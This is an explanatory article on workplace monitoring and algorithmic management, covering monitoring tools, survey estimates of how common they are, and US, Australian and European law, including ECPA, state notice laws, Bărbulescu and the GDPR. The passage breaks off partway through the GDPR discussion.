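# Workplace Monitoring: What the Law Allows, What Reformers Propose and What Remains Unregulated

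## What employers monitor and which laws could apply

Workplace monitoring, also called workplace surveillance, is the use of technology to collect information about workers' activity, communications, location or bodies. Employers do it to protect property, bill clients, prevent accidents, raise output and keep evidence for disputes. Factory managers timed their workers in the late nineteenth century as part of scientific management, and call centres had software for tracking performance by the 1990s. Phones, laptops and scanners have since made monitoring cheap. Workers create a record of their work just by using these devices, and software can sort through far more of that record than any supervisor could read.

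Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, rating performance or recommending discipline. Legislators also use the term "automated decision systems" for software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a human decision. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* that monitoring and algorithmic management tend to occur together because algorithms need data and are the easiest way to process digital data. But an employer can have one without much of the other, for example by using door badges only to log arrivals.

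### What the tools record

Computer-activity software runs on a work laptop or phone. Products on the market by 2021 counted a worker's active hours, listed the applications in use, logged keystrokes and took screenshots, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* (2021). Some products also score productivity by how much a worker types, clicks or uses particular programs, so time spent thinking or talking to a colleague may count as idleness. Employers can usually read email and chat messages on their own systems without buying extra software.

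Warehouses monitor workers mainly through handheld scanners. Each barcode scan links an item to a time, a place and the worker who is logged in. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Amazon continuously tracks many of its warehouse employees through scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. This kind of timing has spread well beyond manual work. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report, a pharmacist at a medical clinic said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient.

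Employers collect location data from GPS units in vehicles, phone apps and electronic badges. Trucking companies combine it with data from sensors and cameras in the cab that record speed and whether the driver is watching the road. Microphones have become more useful to employers now that software can process speech. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes call-centre programs that follow the content and tone of a conversation and suggest what the worker should say next. In early 2026 Burger King announced a headset assistant that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you".

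Wearable devices record movement, location or bodily signals such as heart rate. Some of this data is biometric, meaning that it measures the body or behaviour. Certain laws cover biometric data only when an employer uses it to identify a person.

### From a scan to a warning

Legal rules differ for four steps: collecting data, drawing inferences from it, using it to make decisions and sharing it. The example of a hypothetical warehouse worker can illustrate these steps.

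Over a seven-hour shift, the worker's scanner records 630 scans, each with a time, a shelf and a login. The usual legal questions about this collection are whether the employer told the worker about it, whether it had a permitted reason, and whether it gathered more data than it needed.

Software then divides the number of scans by the hours worked, which gives 90 an hour, and compares that with a target of 100 to give the worker a pace score of 90. It also marks a fourteen-minute gap between two scans as idle time. These inferences can be wrong even if every scan is accurate, because the scanner doesn't record what slowed the count, such as a jammed conveyor, a run of heavy items, a visit to the toilet or a bad back. For these inferences, rules about accuracy and discrimination matter more than rules about notice.

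Under company policy, three shifts with a score below 95 trigger a written warning. The software may send the warning itself, or a supervisor may check the score first. The supervisor's check is a form of human review, in which a person examines an automated output before or after it affects a worker. The consequences can go beyond a warning. In 2021 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth described Amazon warehouses where managers pressed workers to cut their "time off-task" and where missing a productivity goal could lead to automatic dismissal. Dismissal law becomes relevant at this step, along with any limits on decisions that software makes alone.

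Finally, the scanner software belongs to a vendor, which stores the scans and scores on its own servers and keeps them after the worker leaves. The vendor's contract with the employer largely determines what happens to the data next, and the worker is not a party to that contract. Some common monitoring programs have passed workers' names and email addresses to outside companies, according to a university investigation cited by ABC News.

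A law can regulate one step of monitoring strictly and leave the others unregulated. A notice law, for example, lets an employer monitor workers as long as it tells them, so this employer might comply by putting a paragraph in the staff handbook, without changing the target, the warning or the vendor's copy.

### How common monitoring is

Published estimates run from 14.5% to 90%, depending on who answers and what counts.

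The highest figures come from a survey of managers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports responses from more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, first published in February 2025. The survey covered 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, such as allocating schedules; seven for monitoring them, from working time to the tone of calls; and four for evaluating them, such as leaderboards. A firm counted as an adopter if it used at least one of them. By this definition, 90% of US managers worked for an adopter, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

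The OECD attributes these high totals to its broad definition, which counts even a program that only records working hours. The number of tools per firm and the figures for individual tools are more informative. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while most European firms used three to five, as Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues note. Among the US firms, 55% monitored workers' conversations, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD.

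Surveys of workers produce lower and more specific numbers. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues analysed telephone interviews that the polling firm Ipsos conducted with 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU states between October 2024 and January 2025. The monitoring questions were yes-or-no questions that began with "To your knowledge". For the United States, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) used answers from 1,273 employed adults whom YouGov surveyed online in July 2024, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Respondents said how regularly their organisation used each practice, and the results count those who answered "all the time" or "some of the time".

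| What the question covered | EU employees, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | US workers, Hertel-Fernandez |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | No separate question |
| Entry, exit or movement, for instance by swipe card | 36% | Part of the location question |
| Location | 8% in a work vehicle; 4% by sensors in the workplace | 27% |
| Cameras | 14% | 45% |
| Use of computers and phones | 14% internet; 12% calls or emails; 11% keystrokes, screen or documents | 52% of those who regularly use such devices at work |
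| Speed or quality of work | No separate question | 37% |
| Automatic allocation of shifts or schedules | 24% | 34% |
| Automatic allocation of tasks | 21% | 32% |

Of the American respondents, 68% reported at least one kind of monitoring. The 52% for computers and phones applies only to the 83% of workers who regularly use them, so it amounts to about 43% of all workers.

The European and American surveys asked different questions about cameras, so the table does not show that American employers point cameras at three times as many workers. The European interviewers asked about cameras used "to monitor your activities". The American question, in the wording that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published online with the survey, covered cameras that monitor "your work or workplace". A cashier who stands under a security camera could truthfully answer no to the European question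 and yes to the American one.

The share of employees counted as monitored also depends on the threshold. In January and February 2025, the American Job Quality Survey, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth presents alongside the 2024 results, asked how much employers used technology to monitor work performance. About 42% of employees reported at least a little, and 26% reported more than a little. Another 17% were not sure, and workers can report only the monitoring they know about.

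Estimates of algorithmic management differ widely, even when they come from the same survey. Using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 17% of workers to a large or some extent, allocates tasks to 16% and determines working times for 10%. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), uses the same survey to report that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of workers. Eurofound's three shares would add up to that only if almost no worker were counted in more than one, so the 42.3% figure very probably rests on a looser count. The study also cites 51.3% of workers from a Eurobarometer poll and 14.5% of firms from a 2024 survey of enterprises, and De Micheli, Dente and colleagues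 advise caution with all these figures.

The figure is higher again in samples from heavily monitored sectors. *Computer in command* (2024), published by the European progressive think tank FEPS, found that 76% of Nordic union members in work such as warehousing and telemarketing were exposed to algorithmic management.

Figures for particular tools are more useful for judging legal proposals than totals, which count swipe cards and keystroke loggers together. Exposure also varies by occupation, country, employer size and race. In the Commission's survey, 60% of heavy-truck drivers reported that their vehicle was tracked, compared with 8% of employees overall, and half of Romanian employees reported cameras, compared with 5% of German employees. In the United States, 88% of workers in organisations of 1,000 or more people reported some monitoring, compared with 43% in organisations with fewer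 than ten. Black workers reported it more often than White workers (82% compared with 65%), a gap that researchers at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth attribute to the occupations and industries in which they work.

### The bodies of law

Privacy and data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful ground for using personal data, must tell workers what it collects and must use only what a stated purpose requires. Whether monitoring is lawful then depends largely on proportionality, which means that it must serve a legitimate aim and intrude no more than that aim justifies. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions. De Micheli and colleagues see its reliance on individual consent and its lack of a collective dimension as weaknesses in the workplace. The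 United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though some states have notice laws. In Australia, New South Wales has a workplace surveillance statute based largely on notice.

Labour relations law concerns workers as a group. US federal law protects employees who organise, so monitoring aimed at union activity can be unlawful. Union organisers reported electronic surveillance in 14% of federally supervised union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021, according to figures cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Many European countries have works councils, which are elected by employees and have legal rights to be informed and consulted. On some matters they also have a right of co-determination, which means a measure cannot go ahead until the council or an arbitrator agrees. Individual employment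 law governs what an employer can do about a worker's bad score. British and Australian statutes let many employees challenge an unfair dismissal. Most American private-sector workers without a union have no such protection, and an employer can generally dismiss them over a pace score even if it is wrong.

Discrimination law prohibits worse treatment on grounds such as sex, race, age or disability. It often also prohibits neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. Setting the same scan target for every worker could disadvantage a worker with a disability, whom the employer may have a duty to accommodate. But the protected grounds are limited. De Micheli and colleagues point out that EU equality law contains no safeguard against algorithmic bias related to socioeconomic status or type of employment.

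Health and safety law requires employers to protect workers from hazards, which can include a dangerous pace of work or the strain of constant monitoring. EU rules cover psychosocial risks in principle but set no duties specific to algorithmic management. The link between monitoring and a hazard can be hard to establish in a particular case. Hertel-Fernandez recounts that regulators in Washington state cited Amazon for forcing warehouse and delivery workers to work at unsafe speeds, partly through productivity tracking, but a judge later cleared the company.

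Two newer EU laws span these fields. The Platform Work Directive contains detailed rules on automated management, but only for people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. The AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. The OECD notes that many management tools involve no AI, and a score that divides scans by hours may well fall outside the Act.

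### Four views of what the law should do

Defenders of employer discretion would let firms choose how to monitor workers as long as they tell them about it. Advocates of data protection would make employers justify each use of a worker's data and give workers the right to see, correct and contest that data. Supporters of collective bargaining would give unions and works councils a say, and on some matters a veto, over which monitoring tools employers introduce and how they use them. Those who favour fixed limits would ban certain practices and cap the pace of work employers may demand, even when workers have been notified or have consented.

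## The case for employer discretion with notice to workers

Supporters of employer discretion see monitoring as part of managing. An employer owns the laptops, vehicles and buildings, pays for workers' time, and may have to answer in court when a worker harasses a colleague or leaks a customer's data. Supporters conclude that the law should intervene only against particular abuses. Even Bortnick, who argues for stronger protections in California in *Restoring Reasonable Expectations to Privacy at Work*, agrees that an employer's right to control work would be meaningless without some idea of what workers are doing.

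### What employers want monitoring for

Some of the most detailed statements of this case come from California, where the state's Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) has led business coalitions against a series of monitoring bills. CalChamber writes to legislators as an advocate and tends to interpret each bill as broadly as the wording allows, but its letters are specific about why employers monitor workers.

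One of these bills, AB 1331, would originally have barred monitoring in break rooms and cafeterias and made employers switch off monitoring tools during workers' breaks. In reply, CalChamber's *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* described hospitals that use cameras to protect patients and deter theft of medicines, and manufacturers that use key cards to track who enters rooms holding classified information. Cameras in a company vehicle can expose a reckless driver or clear one not at fault in a crash. A second CalChamber letter, also titled *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* (2025), listed incidents its members had dealt with in break rooms and similar areas, including theft, stalking, drug sales and fights, but gave no figures for how often they happened.

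Data security is another reason to give employers discretion. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, argue that monitoring should target the "insider threat", a person with authorised access who damages or leaks an organisation's assets, deliberately or by mistake. They cite an estimate by DTEX, which sells software for detecting such threats, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. Security software also has to run all the time. CalChamber pointed out that a program that checks for suspicious logins cannot stop whenever a remote worker steps away from the laptop.

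The security argument is strong against rules that would make employers switch tools on and off, but it does little to justify counting keystrokes to measure effort. It can also be a reason to collect less data, since Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive logging buries important alerts among trivial ones. Workers seem to make a similar distinction. *Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian poll in which 69% of workers accepted monitoring to protect company property and 68% for health and safety, but only 44% for tracking productivity. Employers also expect monitoring to raise output, although the evidence on that is mixed.

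Employers also keep records because they may need them as evidence. A 2022 California bill, AB 1651, would have allowed them to collect worker data only where "strictly necessary" for one of seven purposes, with a fine of $20,000 per violation. CalChamber (2022) objected that an employer would have to read a worker's personal emails to find out which to delete, and that the deletions could destroy proof of harassment or unpaid wages. The bill would also have required independent corroboration before an employer could discipline anyone based on monitoring. CalChamber said this could prevent a company from disciplining a driver whom its software had caught speeding in a school zone.

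The remaining objections concern cost and litigation. A test such as "strictly necessary" has no settled meaning until courts apply it, so employers would bear legal costs to learn what it allows. CalChamber argued that because AB 1331 let workers sue, it would force businesses to either shut down their security systems or face unavoidable lawsuits. In April 2026 its chief executive, Jennifer Barrera, said that a group of AI bills would worsen the state's "affordability crisis" (CalChamber, 2026). Neither of the AB 1331 letters includes an estimate of compliance costs, so it is hard to weigh this objection against the bill's benefits.

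Legislators have since met several of these objections. The version of AB 1331 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 mainly bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts tools that infer emotions or collect neural data. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that the bill's author removed workers' right to sue before it passed, but the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still described the bill as including that right.

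### Freedom of contract and the role of notice

The moral premise of this view is freedom of contract. Adults may decide which terms of work to accept, and monitoring is one of those terms, like pay or hours. A worker who dislikes it can turn the job down, ask for more money or accept less pay somewhere that monitors less. The argument requires notice because people cannot agree to a practice they don't know about, so secret monitoring is a problem even for those who would let employers monitor almost anything.

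Some survey evidence fits the premise. Bortnick cites a 2018 Harris poll in which 71% of respondents said they would refuse a job that involved monitoring without prior notice, while 64% said employers who gave notice had a right to monitor devices for security. In a 2023 survey, 48% of workers said they would take a pay cut to be free of surveillance, which suggests many people put a price on privacy. But DTEX published the first poll, and ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, published the second. Both recorded what people said they would do, and few employers offer a choice between a monitored job and an unmonitored one at lower pay.

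The main objection is that workers who need a job cannot bargain freely over its terms. *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), the staff analysis of AB 1883 for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that privacy should presumably not be a commodity that people must exchange for employment. A defender can answer that workers bargain over pay from the same weak position, and that the law responds by setting a minimum wage and leaving the rest to agreement. That answer also allows a few fixed limits on monitoring. CalChamber itself did not object to AB 1331's prohibition on physically implanting devices.

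Employers and their critics also disagree about how much a notice should contain. In Privacy Daily's *Calif Workplace Surveillance Bill Clears Assembly Committee* (2025), CalChamber's Ashley Hoffman said the group did not object to "some level of disclosures" about data used to discipline workers. But a year later, CalChamber led the opposition to AB 1898, a bill that consisted almost entirely of notice requirements. It would have required employers to notify workers of each AI tool 90 days before first using it, and to state the tool's purpose, the data it collected, the decisions it affected and any quotas it set. The maximum penalty was $500 per violation.

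The coalition argued that AB 1898's definitions were so broad that basic scheduling software could trigger a notice, and that employers would have to send every worker an annual list of tools that might reveal how their security systems worked, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with similar provisions in 2025, criticising its "unfocused notification requirements". AB 1898 stalled in committee in May 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1898* (2026). CalChamber's *SB 238 (Smallwood-Cuevas) Workplace Surveillance Tools* (2025) had made the security point more forcefully, calling a proposal to publish employers' tools online a "roadmap for bad actors".

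The security concern is a good reason to withhold technical details, but not to keep a warehouse worker from learning that her employer uses a scanner to set her quota. If notice is what makes her agreement meaningful, a general statement that the company monitors its systems gives her little to agree to. Employers who rely on freedom of contract therefore have some reason to accept fuller notices than their associations have supported.

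### The two federal communications statutes

American law largely follows the employer-discretion view. No federal statute regulates workplace monitoring as such. The closest is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), which extended an older wiretapping law to email and other electronic messages and created the Stored Communications Act. Roughly, the wiretapping provisions cover capturing messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act covers access to messages in storage.

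Unlawful interception is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages, as the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* explains. Employers can usually rely on one of two exceptions.

The first is consent. A private party may intercept a communication if one participant has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An employer therefore needs its worker's consent, but not that of the customer or spouse at the other end. Workers normally give consent by signing a policy, and courts may infer it when a worker keeps using a system after clear notice. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

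The second exception is for business use. The statute prohibits interception by means of a "device", which it defines to exclude telephone equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. A federal appeals court applied this exception under the earlier wiretapping law in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983). A company had told its sales staff that it monitored sales calls, and a supervisor listened to a saleswoman's conversation with a friend about a job interview. The court held that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not extend to personal ones, and that the business exception let the supervisor listen only long enough to recognise the call as personal. Because workers' consent extends only as far as the notice they were given, employers have a reason to write their notices broadly.

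Much monitoring falls outside the wiretapping provisions because courts have generally required that the employer capture a message in transit. In *Rene v. G.F. Fishers* (2011), an employer's keystroke logger recorded a worker's passwords. A federal court in Indiana rejected her federal interception claim, reasoning that the program picked up signals between the keyboard and the computer rather than a message travelling over a network.

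The Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorised access to the systems that hold people's messages, but it exempts access authorised by the service provider. An employer that runs its own email system is the provider. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), an insurer suspected one of its agents of disloyalty and searched its own server for his emails. A federal appeals court held that the exemption covered the search.

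The exemption does not cover accounts that other companies run. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a fitness company used login details saved on its computer to read a former employee's Hotmail account. Its handbook said staff had no privacy on company systems, but the messages were on Microsoft's servers. As Gelman and colleagues recount, the court found a violation and barred the company from using the emails in the case.

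### Reasonable expectations of privacy

Where the communications statutes don't apply, a worker may still be able to sue under state law for the tort of intrusion upon seclusion. She has to show that someone intentionally intruded on a place, conversation or matter in which she reasonably expected privacy, and that a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive. A policy that announces monitoring lowers how much privacy workers can reasonably expect, and a sound business purpose makes the intrusion less offensive.

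The California Supreme Court applied the test in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009). The director of a residential home for abused children learned that someone was viewing pornography on an office computer at night, so he hid a camera in the office that two women shared during the day. He ran it only after they had gone home, and it never filmed them. The court agreed that the women could reasonably expect their employer not to film them secretly in a closed office. But they lost because the intrusion was not highly offensive, since the director had a serious reason for the surveillance and kept it narrow.

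An employee's signature on a monitoring policy can defeat a privacy claim at the first step, even for a computer at home. CalChamber cites *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002) for the principle that employees have less privacy on equipment their employer owns. An insurance company had given an executive one computer for the office and another for his house. After it dismissed him for viewing pornography at work, he sued, and the company asked to inspect the home computer. A California appeals court rejected his privacy objection, relying heavily on a policy he had signed that let the company monitor both machines. Because the decision rested on his agreement as well as on ownership, it supports a narrower point than CalChamber draws from it.

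Courts in other states have given ownership less weight. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee had used a company laptop to email her lawyer through a personal webmail account, and the laptop had automatically saved copies of the pages. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that she could still expect those emails to be private. The company's policy was ambiguous, and the court added that even a clear policy could not have entitled the company to read them.

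Government workers are also protected by the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which does not bind private employers. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that public employees may have a reasonable expectation of privacy at work, depending on what its lead opinion called the "operational realities" of the workplace. Any search must have a legitimate purpose and a reasonable scope.

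*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) applied these principles to text messages. The police department in Ontario, California, gave pagers to Jeff Quon and other officers, and its contract with the pager company charged extra for use above a monthly limit. The department's written policy told staff to expect no privacy when using city computers and email, and a lieutenant said this covered the pagers too. But the lieutenant also told Quon he wouldn't audit the messages as long as Quon paid the extra charges. After Quon went over the limit several times, the police chief wanted to know whether it was too low for the officers' work. The department obtained two months of transcripts from the pager company and removed the messages Quon sent off duty. Of the 456 messages he sent or received during working hours in one of those months, at most 57 concerned work, and some of the others were sexually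 explicit.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the search because the city had a legitimate reason for checking the limit, and reading two months of on-duty messages was not excessive for that purpose. The justices assumed that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy but declined to decide the point because they were reluctant to set broad rules for a technology that was still changing. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, conclude from the case that courts will generally uphold monitoring that is work-related, limited in scope and based on a clear policy. That is a fair reading, but *Quon* offers little guidance on software that records everything a worker does, every day, when the employer has no particular question to answer.

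The case also showed a limit of the provider exception. An outside company ran the pager service, and a lower court had held that the company broke the Stored Communications Act by giving the transcripts to the city. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place.

### What notice laws require

A few states have turned notice from a sensible precaution into a duty.

A 1998 Connecticut law requires employers to tell workers in writing which types of electronic monitoring they may use. Posting the notice where workers can readily see it is enough. Employers may monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect unlawful conduct, a violation of someone's legal rights or a hostile work environment, and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

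Delaware's 2001 law covers telephone calls, email and internet use. An employer can show workers a notice each day they use its email or internet service, or give them a single notice that they acknowledge. The penalty is $100 per violation.

Since 2022, New York has required employers that monitor telephone, email or internet use to notify workers in writing when they are hired, obtain a written or electronic acknowledgement, and display a notice in the workplace. The notice can be very general, stating only that the employer may monitor these activities at any time and by any lawful means. The state attorney general can seek penalties of $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for a third.

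None of the three laws requires an employer to justify its monitoring, limit what it collects or explain how it will use the results. Maine went further in 2026, according to Gelman and colleagues, by also requiring employers to disclose their monitoring to applicants during interviews and by restricting audiovisual monitoring in workers' homes.

New South Wales has a fuller version of the same approach in its Workplace Surveillance Act 2005, which covers cameras, tracking devices and computer monitoring. Employers must normally give 14 days' written notice stating what kind of surveillance they will use, how it will work, when it will start, and whether it will be continuous or intermittent. Cameras must be visible, with signs at the entrances, and computer monitoring must follow a policy that workers can reasonably be assumed to know and understand. Employers need a magistrate's permission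 to monitor secretly, and the magistrate can grant it only for investigating suspected unlawful activity at work.

The Act also sets some limits that apply even when employers give notice. Employers may not monitor toilets, showers or changing rooms, and may use and disclose surveillance records only for certain purposes. They may not monitor off-duty workers, except for their use of equipment the employer provides. An employer that follows these rules can still monitor a worker's computer all day without showing that it needs to.

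In March 2026 Farthing and colleagues of the University of Technology Sydney found that Australian law as a whole is complex and ambiguous and has "important gaps" in its protection of workers. The rules differ between states, and only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have surveillance statutes specific to the workplace. Elsewhere employers often rely on consent, for which they put a generic disclosure in a contract or policy and may treat silence as agreement. Farthing and colleagues regard this consent as a fiction because workers who object may lose their jobs. They favour a federal requirement that organisations handle personal information fairly and reasonably whether or not a person has consented, and the federal government has committed to introducing such a test. They also argue that the uncertainty harms employers, who often don't know what they may do.

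### An example: screenshots at home

Suppose an accounting firm gives an employee a laptop with software that takes a screenshot every five minutes while she works at home. When she joined, she signed a policy allowing the firm to monitor all use of company equipment. One screenshot shows a spreadsheet, another a chat with a client, and a third a message from her doctor in her personal webmail.

| US rule | If the firm owns the laptop | If the worker owns the laptop |
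|---|---|---|
| ECPA's wiretapping provisions | The spreadsheet is not a message in transit. If capturing the chat or the doctor's message counts as interception, her signed policy probably supplies consent. | A policy about "company equipment" does not clearly cover her laptop, so the firm needs separate consent. |
| Stored Communications Act | The firm may read images stored on its own system. It may not use a password visible in one of them to open her webmail. | The same ban protects her webmail. Files kept only on the laptop generally fall outside the Act, but installing software without her permission could break computer-misuse laws. |
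| Intrusion upon seclusion | The policy defeats most claims about her work. She has a better claim over the doctor's message, especially if a manager studies it. | She can expect more privacy, particularly in personal files and after hours. |
| Fourth Amendment | It does not apply, because the firm is private. A public employer would need a legitimate purpose and a reasonable scope, as in *Quon*. | It still does not apply to the firm. A public employer would find the search harder to justify, since the pagers in *Quon* belonged to the city. |
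| New York and Delaware notice laws | If the software captures email or internet use, the firm must give notice in the form described above. | The same duty applies, because it does not depend on who owns the device. |
| Connecticut notice law | It probably does not apply, because it covers information collected on the employer's premises. | The same. |

If the firm owns the laptop and has a signed policy, it can lawfully take nearly all of these screenshots. It doesn't have to show that it needs one every five minutes, or that a less intrusive check would fail. If the worker owns the laptop, the firm can't rely on property rights and needs her consent, but it can make that consent a condition of the job. In New South Wales, the firm could keep recording the use of its own laptop after she finished work, but it would have to stop recording hers.

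Recording sound is harder for an employer to justify than taking screenshots, whoever owns the laptop. Farthing and colleagues describe Safetrac, a compliance training company in the Australian state of Victoria, which reportedly installed software on the laptops of staff working from home. The software let supervisors turn on the microphones without the workers' knowledge, and it recorded for up to ten hours a day over two months. In the United States, a signed policy would help an employer only with conversations the worker took part in. If her laptop recorded her partner and child talking in the next room, neither of them would have consented, and the employer could be liable for unlawful interception.

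## The case for limiting monitoring through data protection law

The accounting firm in the last example never had to explain why it needed a screenshot every five minutes, and supporters of data protection law would require it to. They argue that people keep a right to private life at work, because anyone who spends most of the day there will sometimes take a call from a doctor, confide in a colleague or complain about a manager. An employer may still collect information about its staff, but it needs a good reason for each use, may collect only what that reason requires, and must be able to prove both to a regulator or a court. It must also tell workers about the monitoring, but telling them does not excuse it from the other duties.

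### Private life at work in human rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU state. The leading case on how it applies to workplace monitoring is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest who had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules prohibited personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring messages. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice saying it had dismissed a colleague partly for private use of the internet and telephone, and that it would monitor misconduct carefully. Bărbulescu signed the notice sometime between 3 and 13 July. The company recorded his messages in real time from 5 to 13 July.

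On the last of those days, the company asked him to explain his personal use of the internet, and he replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after its first request, the company sent a second one with a 45-page transcript containing messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

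An American court would probably have asked whether the company's rules left Bărbulescu any reasonable expectation of privacy. The Strasbourg judges left that question open because, in their view, an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. Since the employer was a private company, they asked whether Romania had done enough to protect him from it. They gave states wide discretion over how to regulate monitoring but listed six factors for national courts to consider. SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017) reports that they found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated Article 8 because its courts had not protected him adequately.

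The Court applied the same factors to hidden cameras in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). The manager of a Spanish supermarket had noticed that stock levels did not match sales, and monthly losses grew from about €8,000 to about €25,000. He installed visible cameras and hidden ones pointed at the tills, but told staff only about the visible ones. The company then dismissed several employees for theft. The five who brought the case were three cashiers and two sales assistants, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Video surveillance at work*.

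| What national courts should consider | Bărbulescu's messages | The supermarket's hidden cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the employer gave clear notice in advance | The notice threatened monitoring but did not mention reading messages, and he may have signed it after the recording began. | Staff knew only about the visible cameras. |
| How far the monitoring went, how long it lasted and who saw the results | The company recorded the content of his messages for nine days. | The cameras filmed an area open to the public for ten days, and few people watched the footage. |
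| Whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content | The Romanian courts named risks such as damage to computer systems, but nobody suggested he had caused any. | Heavy losses gave the manager grounds to suspect several employees of theft. |
| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | The Romanian courts did not examine this properly. | A warning to staff might have defeated the purpose. |
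| What the consequences were, and whether the employer used the results only for its stated aim | He lost his job, the most severe penalty available. | The workers lost their jobs, but the company used the footage only to deal with the thefts. |
| Whether the worker had adequate safeguards | He did not know that the company could read the content of his messages. | The workers could have complained to the data protection regulator or sued under data protection law. |

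The supermarket's hidden cameras broke a Spanish law that required it to tell staff about video surveillance. The Court still found no violation of the Convention, by fourteen votes to three. Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) attributes the result to the "weighty justification" for the cameras and to the workers' failure to use their remedies under data protection law. The judges added that a slight suspicion of theft would not have justified hidden cameras.

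The result resembles that of *Hernandez v. Hillsides* in California, where the court also excused brief and narrow secret filming because the employer had a serious reason for it. The European factors matter more when software records every worker all day and the employer suspects no one. The employer would have trouble showing that such monitoring was limited in extent and that no less intrusive method would have worked. A signed policy would not settle the case, though it often does in the United States.

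But the factors are hard to apply in advance, because a court weighs them together afterwards. The Convention is also a slow remedy for individual workers. Bărbulescu won ten years after his dismissal, and the Court awarded him only €1,365 for legal costs, treating its finding of a violation as sufficient compensation for the rest.

### How the GDPR applies step by step

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, turns similar ideas into duties an employer must meet before and during monitoring. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to a worker's pace score as well as the scans used to calculate it. The warehouse employer described earlier would have to take the following steps.

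**Lawful basis.** Article 6 lists six grounds for using personal data. Employers mostly rely on three: performing a contract, complying with a legal obligation and pursuing "legitimate interests". An employer has to record hours to pay wages, for example, so the employment contract justifies that record. Consent is rarely valid, because workers can seldom refuse freely. For the pace score, the employer would probably rely on its legitimate interest in running the warehouse efficiently. It would have to show that the score is necessary for that purpose and that the worker's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. The worker can object on grounds relating to her situation, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

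Under the principle of purpose limitation, an employer must state a specific purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. If it introduced scanners to track stock, it cannot simply start using the scans for discipline. An employer can avoid much of this difficulty by naming both purposes at the start, but it then has to justify both.

**Data minimisation.** Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. If a weekly average is enough to decide who needs training, the employer should not give supervisors every scan. It must also delete data it no longer needs. Eurofound's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes minimisation as a serious challenge for employers that use sensors and machine learning, which depend on collecting large amounts of data. Personal data must also be accurate, but this rule may not help the worker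 much with her pace score, which is arithmetically correct even if it ignores a jammed conveyor.

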